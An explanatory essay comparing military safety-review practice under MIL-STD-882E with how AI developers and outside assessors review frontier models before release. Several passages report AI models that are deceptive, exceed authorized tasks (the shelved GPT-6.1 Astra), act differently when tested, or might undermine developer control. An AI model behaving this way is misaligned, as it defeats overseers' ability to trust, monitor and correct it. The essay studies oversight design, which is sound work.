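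On 10 February 2021, Pentagon standardization officials decided to create a joint working group. Federal law requires agencies to use civilian standards where that is lawful and practical, so the group first looked for a civilian replacement that met ten essential requirements. According to Hales, it found none, and in March 2023 the council that oversees military standards asked it to consult standards organizations and list the gaps in revision E.

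The group began the list that May and expected it to take two or three months. By October 2024 it had 62 gaps, each with a priority and a proposed correction, and had scheduled six meetings to discuss them. DeLuca and Vega's briefing does not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern AI. The group had not yet sent its questions to the standards organizations. If the council approves a revision, the Air Force will prepare revision F in increments and then decide what to leave for a revision G.

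Revision E is still the current standard in late 2026, almost six years after the Air Force's draft. EverySpec's catalog entry, *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, lists it as active.

### Whether tailoring is enough

There is a good case for keeping revision E and adapting it to each system. The standard already has a category called "Autonomous", and Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in how it rates AI functions. A general method also goes out of date more slowly than a list of techniques. If the Pentagon had written detailed instructions for neural networks in 2012, engineers would probably be struggling to get rid of them now.

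A program can also easily add to the standard by writing AI work that suits its system into the contract, including Nagy's fourteen tasks, much as LaRue and Ruiz borrow from a car safety standard. A defender of the standard could also argue that the fallback rule is working correctly when it marks a neural network High, because nobody knows how the network decides and a senior official should be told that before signing.

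This argument is convincing about rating a hazard but weaker about the evidence. Tailoring lets a program add work, but the software rules are among the standard's binding general requirements. A program that wants to drop the code analysis therefore has to persuade its customer and the board to accept something else, and the standard doesn't define an adequate substitute. Two programs with similar networks could reach very different agreements, and the one with the more persuasive manager might do less work. Nagy complained in 2022 that working groups were using "ad-hoc approaches" with no reference for what works, and called this dangerous.

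Tailoring also requires expertise. A safety engineer who has never trained a network will find it hard to decide which tasks matter, and Green lists the safety workforce's lack of understanding of AI among the problems. Most programs would probably do better with a short official list of acceptable evidence, which they could depart from for good reasons, than with a rigid rule or no guidance.

### The 2025 testing guidebook

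The Pentagon has published more about testing AI than about analyzing its hazards. The guidebook of February 2025 is for government teams that test systems during development. In it, the Department of Defense says that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It gives several reasons:

- engineers cannot fully predict a model's outputs
- small changes in the input can change the answer
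- some models are too complex or opaque to understand
- a model has a vast number of adjustable values
- its behavior depends in complicated ways on its training data

Developers also change these systems often, so a test result for last month's version of the launcher's network may not hold for this month's, even if the camera and the firing computer are the same.

The department recommends involving testers while developers are still building the model. Before the contractor trains the final version for the launcher, a tester could notice that no photograph shows a sailor at night. Testers should also help write requirements that somebody can check in practice. A maximum number of misses on a stated set of night photographs might qualify, but "recognize people reliably" is too vague.

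Another recommendation is to supplement physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a system can do. Engineers might prove, for example, that no small change in brightness could switch the system's classification of a particular picture from "occupied" to "clear". Such a proof covers far more variations of the picture than engineers could test. But Kroll and Berzins caution that these proofs rest on assumptions that are hard to confirm. A proof about brightness also would not show whether the system can detect a sailor hidden behind a crate.

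The department also wants testing to inform how troops use the system, including how far they should trust it. This might have helped the Patriot crews, who had been trained for a different kind of war.

The guidebook can help a safety board ask better questions about test evidence, but it does not replace the missing rules. It does not amend MIL-STD-882E, so a program that followed all of the guidebook's advice would still have to record High risk for a network at index 1. The department left a fuller account of safety engineering and of testing generative AI to later editions.

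### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Some weapons need a separate approval that is easily confused with a safety board's review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets policy for autonomous functions in weapons and aims to make their failures rarer and less harmful. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

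The definition concerns what a weapon does, not how engineers built it. It would cover a weapon that chooses its own targets by handwritten rules, but not a missile that uses a neural network only to navigate toward a target that a person chose, even though the missile's software might be much harder to analyze.

The weapons covered by the review need approval at two points, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group from several Pentagon offices, including those responsible for law, AI and operational testing, supports the process.

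| | Safety board | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the program found its hazards and dealt with them? | Should the department develop or field this autonomous weapon? |
| Who decides | Technical experts from outside the program | Three very senior officials |
| When | Several times during development, and after changes that affect safety | Before formal development and before fielding |
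| Result | Findings, and concurrence or nonconcurrence | Approval or refusal |
| In an urgent case | The board reviews the weapon sooner | The deputy secretary may waive the review |

Unlike the Navy's board, the senior officials can stop a program by withholding their approval. But they are less likely than the board to notice that nobody tested the loader sensor with its power off, or that a network's training photographs all show the same uniform. A program that needs both reviews should therefore give the officials the board's findings, so that they know what the engineers could not examine before they decide whether to approve an autonomous weapon.

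Outsiders can say little about how well the senior review works. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. A safety board's findings may also be secret, but the board at least leaves a numbered list of them that a later reviewer with clearance can check.

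The rules may also be changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgment over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. The deadline passed in early September, so a program should check whether the 2023 version is still in force before relying on its procedure.

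## Who reviews an AI model and who may approve its release

Four parties have a say before the Navy puts the rocket launcher into service: the program's engineers, the independent board, the official who accepts the remaining risk and, for the higher risks, the user representative. Every AI developer has people who do the engineers' job and someone who decides whether to release a model. Independent review of AI models is newer and less consistent, and nobody has the user representative's role.

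### The four roles at four developers

OpenAI's written procedure comes closest to the military arrangement. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff examines the evidence about a model's most dangerous abilities and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

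Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to release a model, and they inform the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members, who own no shares in Anthropic, elect some of its directors but have no vote on a release.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2025, a model that reaches certain dangerous levels of ability cannot go on general release until an internal governance body has judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under Microsoft's framework from February 2025, staff write a recommendation, and the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates make the final decision.

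| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The directors, advised by their Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Internal safety teams | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The directors |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety teams | An internal governance body | Google's senior management |
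| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The chief executive and directors |

Companies can rewrite these documents at any time, so anyone relying on a particular power should check the version in force on the day of the release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability. The new rules may well be stricter, but an AI developer can change its own rules when a model nears a threshold, whereas a Navy program manager cannot change the risk matrix when a weapon approaches the High region.

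Outsiders can also find it hard to tell who does the engineers' job. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The Navy's board only advises, as the Safety Advisory Group does, and it does not sign to accept any risk. It would therefore be unfair to criticize the group just for being advisory. A clearer difference is that the Navy's board members must have no responsibility for designing, producing or using the weapon, whereas the Safety Advisory Group's members work for the company that built the model.

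The person who signs also has different incentives. A component acquisition executive is a public official who earns nothing extra when a weapon enters service, while an AI developer's chief executive runs a company that needs revenue from new models and may lose customers if a competitor releases one first. Military officials aren't neutral, because they usually want the weapon and may also control its schedule. But an official who wants a working weapon has less to gain from a bad decision than a company that earns revenue whether or not the decision was sound.

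The military also moves the decision to a more senior official as the risk rises. In the developers' frameworks, a model's abilities determine which safeguards it needs, while the same few people decide about nearly all the powerful models. This keeps the decision with people who know the subject well, but nobody above them reviews a very dangerous model unless the directors choose to step in.

As for the user representative, a large corporate customer can test a model and refuse to buy it, but it speaks only for itself. Many of the people at risk are not customers. If a criminal used a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients would bear the harm. OpenAI's directors' committee and Anthropic's trust are supposed to consider the public, but neither has to concur before a release. A developer could require such a body's concurrence for its most dangerous models without waiting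 for a law.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models, so the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had accused Microsoft of testing the unreleased GPT-4 without the board's approval, in a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022.

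Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that some small tests of Bing had included results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. It is unclear whether the tests harmed anyone.

Even the best experts on the board could not have helped, because nobody brought the test to them. The Navy has a partial remedy. Its rules barred programs from testing a weapon on a ship without an appropriate review, and a ship's captain had good reason to ask for the paperwork before taking explosives aboard. Nobody in a similar position checks for approval when a company adds a model to a search engine. A developer could program its release system to reject any model that lacks a signed approval, so that bypassing the board would at least require a deliberate act.

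People running a small trial may also not think of it as a release. The Navy would need a signed risk acceptance even for a sea trial. An AI review needs a similar rule, because users in a trial can be harmed in the same way as users after the launch.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can refuse to release its own model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework called for stronger safeguards at this level.

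At the end of that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

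This is good evidence that internal review can stop a launch, even at a company under heavy commercial pressure, but weaker evidence that it will do so reliably, because outsiders cannot count the models that had similar test results and went on sale anyway. Nobody outside the company could have required the decision. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra with a reassuring summary of the tests, the public might never have known there was anything to object to.

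A useful record of a decision to refuse release would name the standard the model failed, the person who refused the release, and what changed before the next version passed. The Navy's board records much of this in its numbered findings. A later reviewer could then check whether GPT-6.2 Astra behaved better or the company had relaxed the standard.

### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that the dangers of its models are acceptably low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. One danger they cover is that models could automate research and development, including AI research, which could make new models arrive faster than people can learn to control them.

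METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

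A military board would have issued a finding here, because the design may be safe but the program has not shown it. METR published its review of the first version of the report it received, along with an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anyone can therefore read METR's criticism as it stood before Anthropic responded.

The timing was less like the military's. METR published its review in May 2026, and some of the evidence that persuaded it had appeared only after Anthropic released the model. A Navy program that followed this order would have sailors loading the launcher before the safety review was finished.

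The August report led to a sharper disagreement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

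In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The wording matters because a threshold gives a developer a reason to prefer an estimate below it, much as a program manager has a reason to prefer a rating of 1E to 1D. A reviewer should ask for the range of plausible values and what the developer would do differently if the true value were at the top of that range. If the developer would do a great deal differently, it should probably start before the central estimate crosses the threshold.

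METR could make this criticism only because it had seen the private version. Someone who read only the public report could not have known how close the figure was.

### What outside assessors may see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. Developers use new models internally long before they sell them, and a model that works against its developer could do damage at that stage. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy in use. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

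Apollo Research points to a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that arose much earlier in development than the final tests. A reviewer who sees only the finished model comes in too late, like a safety board that doesn't see the launcher until it is on the pier.

Embedded assessors are a response to this problem. They work for an outside organization but sit in the developer's offices and examine its internal models and records. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such a team access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge, though the two companies then adopted rather different terms.

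Six METR employees now work at Anthropic using company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

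OpenAI began with a set of short projects. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
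- METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. It may set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

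Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers these good choices and welcomes the program, but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right. A consultant who helps fix a model can be very useful, but should not also count as an independent reviewer of it.

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documents. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

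Transluce itself says this access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz both found that the program fell short of what Altman had promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the first phase may be a step toward that promise.

The Navy's board also depends on the program for its data, but it can decline to concur if data are missing. An embedded assessor can only report that something was missing, so every agreement for embedded assessment should let the assessor publish a list of refused requests.

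### What they may publish

Outside assessors' right to publish has improved quickly. A year earlier, OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Contract extracts show that assessors needed written approval before publishing, and that anything an unreleased model produced counted as confidential. OpenAI could in principle have blocked an embarrassing result, although it let several groups publish their work.

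Anthropic's earlier terms were also strict. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers had to take this on trust, because a veto can make a reviewer more cautious before anyone uses it.

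| Assessor | Developer's control over publication | What the assessor may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers at OpenAI, 2025 | Written approval before publication | Whatever OpenAI approves |
| METR at Anthropic, before the October 2026 terms | Veto and redaction of any part | METR disclosed both powers and that Anthropic had used neither |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | No veto, but some required redactions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered to the findings |
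| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | How redactions affected its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Redaction of non-public information, and no results about internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, even though Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. By mid-October, Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic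 had no veto over METR's conclusions.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, but the same information is often both a trade secret and safety evidence. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method makes a model both much more capable and harder to monitor. A competitor would want to know the method, but the public can't judge the danger without knowing something about the method too.

The first big test of the new terms had this problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove information that could help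 other developers go faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

This is much better than silence, and there is a serious reason for the redactions. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that has, in METR's words, "multiple plausible interpretations". The Pentagon handles secrecy by letting other people with clearance read the file. Similarly, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report in the Transluce pilot. An AI developer could go further and let a second outside team read the unredacted evidence and state whether it agrees.

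Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Apollo Research's main argument for embedding was that some of the worst dangers arise before release. The ban keeps the public from hearing about the models this argument concerns, although the directors' committee will hear about them.

Google took part in a similar exercise on different terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies approved what METR could disclose. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

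### Whether the assessors are independent

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

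The last objection is the most serious. Social ties are common in any small technical field, and some members of the Navy's board help programs improve their hazard lists before judging them. METR's reviews don't read like those of a captive evaluator, since METR has twice said publicly that Anthropic's evidence or wording was inadequate. But an evaluator that depends on an invitation has a reason to soften its criticism, and nobody else can tell whether it has.

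The second dependence is financial. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the developer and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to announce that a popular model is unsafe.

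Navy programs also pay for their own reviews, but they can't choose a different board, whereas AI developers choose their assessors. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff members. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. A common fund that paid assessors and assigned them to developers would remove most of this problem without changing the assessors' work.

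Assessors also need employees who will speak frankly. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to its Safety Advisory Group, its Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintain that their dealings with outside parties were within the scope of their jobs. They warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Their account is one side of a dispute over their conduct, but such fear would be a problem even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss them.

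The terms of the Apollo Research pilot could make frank conversation less useful. Apollo Research cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal. The rule protects the company from gossip, but it also lets the company decide whether an employee's warning is published when Apollo Research cannot establish it independently. By contrast, a court reporter at the Navy's board recorded what the program's staff told the members.

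### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

All these arrangements leave the final decision with the developer. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this is wrong in principle. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. They focus mainly on the use of general-purpose models in defense, but their argument also applies to ordinary releases.

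Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the formal analysis of risk, held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. That is the scientific part of the analysis, such as estimating how often a reactor might fail and how many people would die. Another part is about values, because a society has to decide how much risk it will tolerate and in return for what. Starr saw it as a mark of an autocratic society when experts also decide what risk is acceptable.

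Suppose one accident disables one person for a year, and another disables 365 people for a day each. Each causes 365 days of disability in total. Under what Starr called an individual value system, the first accident is worse, because each additional day of disability is worse for a person than the day before. Under a system that counts only total days, the two are equally bad. No test of the machine can show which view is correct, so somebody has to choose. Khlaaf and West think elected representatives and regulators should make that choice after public debate.

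Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the risks people already accept in ordinary life. People outside the industry could debate that figure. Khlaaf and West find that AI has no agreed equivalent, and that developers and "AI safety" organizations have set their own risk tolerances instead. They accuse these groups of using a supposed arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence to justify lower standards for the harms that AI systems could cause now.

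On this view, embedding METR at Anthropic does not solve the problem, because METR's staff are technologists too. They may be more independent than the company's employees, but nobody elected them to decide what the public should tolerate.

Military practice supports part of the argument, since the official who accepts a risk answers to an elected government. But Khlaaf and West also describe MIL-STD-882 as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, which overstates what the standard does. Its risk matrix never forbids a program from going ahead, and the military relies mostly on an official's judgment, rather than a numerical limit, to decide whether a system is safe enough.

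The best reply to Khlaaf and West is that somebody has to decide before the public debate is over. A developer with a finished model must release it, restrict it or withhold it, and each choice implies some tolerance for risk. If developers set no limits until a legislature acted, they would in practice release models without limits. A published company threshold at least gives critics a specific limit to criticize, and legislators could copy it. Such limits can also make a developer more cautious, as OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests.

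Measuring and deciding are also harder to separate than Starr's division implies. An engineer who chooses to test whether a model helps with hacking, but not how it affects lonely teenagers, is already judging which harms matter. A legislator would need a technologist's help even to know which questions to ask.

This reply justifies developers setting their own limits this year, but it does not show that they should keep that power. A company that sets its own limit because no law exists still profits from the limit it chooses, and the longer the arrangement lasts, the more natural it will seem. Developers who accept the reply should therefore publish their limits in terms that a non-specialist can dispute, and support giving the decision to a public body. It would be a bad sign if a company said it had to decide alone because there was no law, while lobbying against one.

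### Four designs for a review board

The people who could review a release fall into four groups, each with a different weakness.

| Design | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Low, because members work for the developer | High, with full knowledge of the model | Days | Whatever the chief executive or directors grant |
| Embedded assessors | Moderate, because they have another employer but need the developer's invitation | High, but few people have it | Weeks to months | None, though they can publish criticism |
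| Shared industry board | Moderate, because rivals would look hard for faults but share an interest in lenient rules | High | Probably weeks, after agreement on trade secrets | Whatever the companies agree by contract |
| Government board | High toward the developer, but open to political pressure | Hard to recruit | Probably months, unless a law sets deadlines | Potentially full, if a law grants it |

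A company board is the easiest to set up and the only one that can keep up with frequent changes to a model. It should exist even if there are other boards, because someone has to prepare the evidence. The company is most likely to ignore its advice when following it would cost the most, and outsiders are unlikely to find out that it did.

Embedded assessors make that failure harder to hide. They also show that outside review need not be too slow, since Transluce's six weeks are about as long as the 45 days military boards get to read a data package. A developer could start such a review while the model is still in training, so that much of the work is finished before launch. The shortage of qualified people is a harder limit, because six assessors can't follow everything a company of thousands does.

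The Deployment Safety Board is the closest example of a shared board, and it had only two member companies, one of which had invested heavily in the other. Reviewers on a board of true competitors would be less friendly. Google's engineers, for example, would probably be eager to find flaws in an OpenAI model, and they would know where to look. They would also learn OpenAI's secrets and might gain from delaying its launch, so the board would need its own staff, who would not return to a rival soon after a review. Competition authorities might also worry about companies jointly deciding when each may sell a product.

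The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran reactors created a joint institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute had some success, but it was backed by a government regulator that could close a plant. An AI industry board without such a regulator would depend on its members choosing to obey rulings that cost them money.

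Only a government board could refuse a release against the developer's will, and such boards are mostly hypothetical for now. OpenAI works with government testing institutes in the United States and Britain, but as partners. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but doesn't require the Commission's approval before release. A government board might also approve a model it should refuse, because the government wants the model for its army or wants to stay ahead of China. Khlaaf and West make this complaint about current American policy.

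The military example suggests that no single body needs to have expertise, independence and the power to refuse approval. The Navy's board has expertise and some independence but cannot refuse approval, while the official who signs has that power but relies on the board for expertise. Reviews of AI models could divide the work in the same way. The company board would prepare the case, embedded assessors would issue written findings, and a public official would decide whether to approve the most dangerous models. The company would still decide on the rest.

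A developer can copy most of this without a law. It could send the assessors' full findings to its directors before the release, require a written answer to each one, and bar the launch of its most dangerous models until a directors' committee concurs. The committee's members should own no shares in the company, and their fees should not depend on its sales. A chief executive who wanted to overrule the assessors would then have to persuade people who gain nothing from the launch. However, the members would not be public officials, and the company could still change the rules.

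## Defining what the board reviews and listing its hazards

Before a safety board can examine the rocket launcher, the program has to specify the launcher's configuration, use and environment. Even for a single sea trial, the Department of Defense ties the risk to a "specified hardware/software configuration". According to *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022), the department's own AI must likewise have "explicit, well-defined uses" and pass tests within those uses.

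The developer of a general-purpose model can specify much less. It can name the version of the weights, but its customers choose the mission and the surroundings. They also complete the configuration by adding their own instructions, files and tools.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the agent and the deployed system. The model interprets information and selects actions. An agent is a model plus the software that gives it memory and tools and runs it step after step. The deployed system also includes other agents, the human operators and their organization. One set of weights can therefore be used in thousands of different systems.

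Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that testers usually assume they can sort a system's behavior into classes, list its inputs in advance and fix the set of tools it connects to. Agents weaken all three assumptions. Suppose a military planning agent proposes moving two units, a maintenance unit and the unit protecting the main attack, which starts in an hour. A tester might put both moves in the class "reassign a unit", test only the harmless one and miss the danger. An agent that keeps memories may also behave differently next month even if nobody has changed its software.

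These conclusions come mostly from reasoning about how agents work, not from experiments. The military already faces this problem in practice, since the Department of War launched a network of AI agents in June 2026 to scan intelligence and offer options to commanders. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims, such as those about a bounded set of missions.

### Khlaaf's proposal

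In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed a way to set such bounds for general-purpose models. Khlaaf recommends basing AI risk assessments on MIL-STD-882E because engineers use it to examine a whole system, including harms that emerge when its parts interact. Khlaaf and four colleagues had adapted the standard in 2022 for models that write code, but they did not explain how to repeat the analysis for a model with many applications.

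The proposal rejects using methods developed for hardware failures on AI models. In one such method, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through a machine's parts and work out how each could break and what would follow. This suits a switch that corrodes at a known rate, but not software. Neural networks are even harder to analyze this way because their designers decide how they learn but not what they learn. Hardware methods remain useful for the equipment around a model, such as the launcher's interrupter.

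Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment with the developer's intentions. In engineering terms, alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what people want the product to do. In Khlaaf's example from automated driving, the system requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane before a turn, while the safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if another driver would have to brake or swerve sharply. A car that always reached the correct lane by forcing others off the road would meet the system requirement but violate the safety requirement.

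The distinction is useful because a developer could otherwise present good alignment results as proof that a product is safe. Poor results are still evidence of danger, since a model that deceives its users or exceeds its authorized tasks, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, is likely to create hazards in almost any product. A board should therefore ask for alignment tests but not treat a pass as sufficient evidence of safety.

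The central part of the proposal is the operational design domain, a stated set of conditions and uses within which a system is designed to behave safely. The idea comes from automated driving, where the conditions include roads, weather, traffic and time of day. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on a city street in snow. Khlaaf replaces these conditions with five categories for AI:

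- **Application:** the field of use, such as health, finance or law
- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, including people whose data the model uses and people who supervise it
- **Vector:** the route by which harm could arise, such as training data or the user interface
- **Protected characteristics:** traits such as race, age and disability that could expose some people to more harm
- **Assets:** what the organization could lose, such as data, money or equipment

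The assessors choose an application, go through the categories and record each hazard they find. In one sample entry, the training data for a skin cancer classifier underrepresents some groups, so the classifier could miss a cancer in a patient whose skin is not white. The assessors then rate the hazard, propose remedies and rate it again, much as they would under the military standard.

Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended application. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design and have no test for vehicles in general. Assessing each application separately lets reviewers start work without first working out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

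There is still a lot of work to do. Khlaaf's sample headings include 8 kinds of user, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which make 6,384 combinations for a single application. Most would be irrelevant, but somebody has to decide which ones. The categories are best used as prompts for people who know the application, because filling in every combination would not prove that the assessors had found every hazard.

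### When people go outside the stated bounds

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every situation, even in driving. This is harder still for a model that people buy partly because they expect to find new uses for it. An operational design domain can show that nobody has reviewed an unforeseen use, which is valuable if somebody checks before that use begins, but it cannot make the use safe.

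Users may also know the bounds and ignore them. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes the official investigation, which found that the car's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways "inconsistent with manufacturer guidance and warnings". The company had stated a bound, but the car did not enforce it. Warnings are among the weakest remedies in the military standard because users can ignore them.

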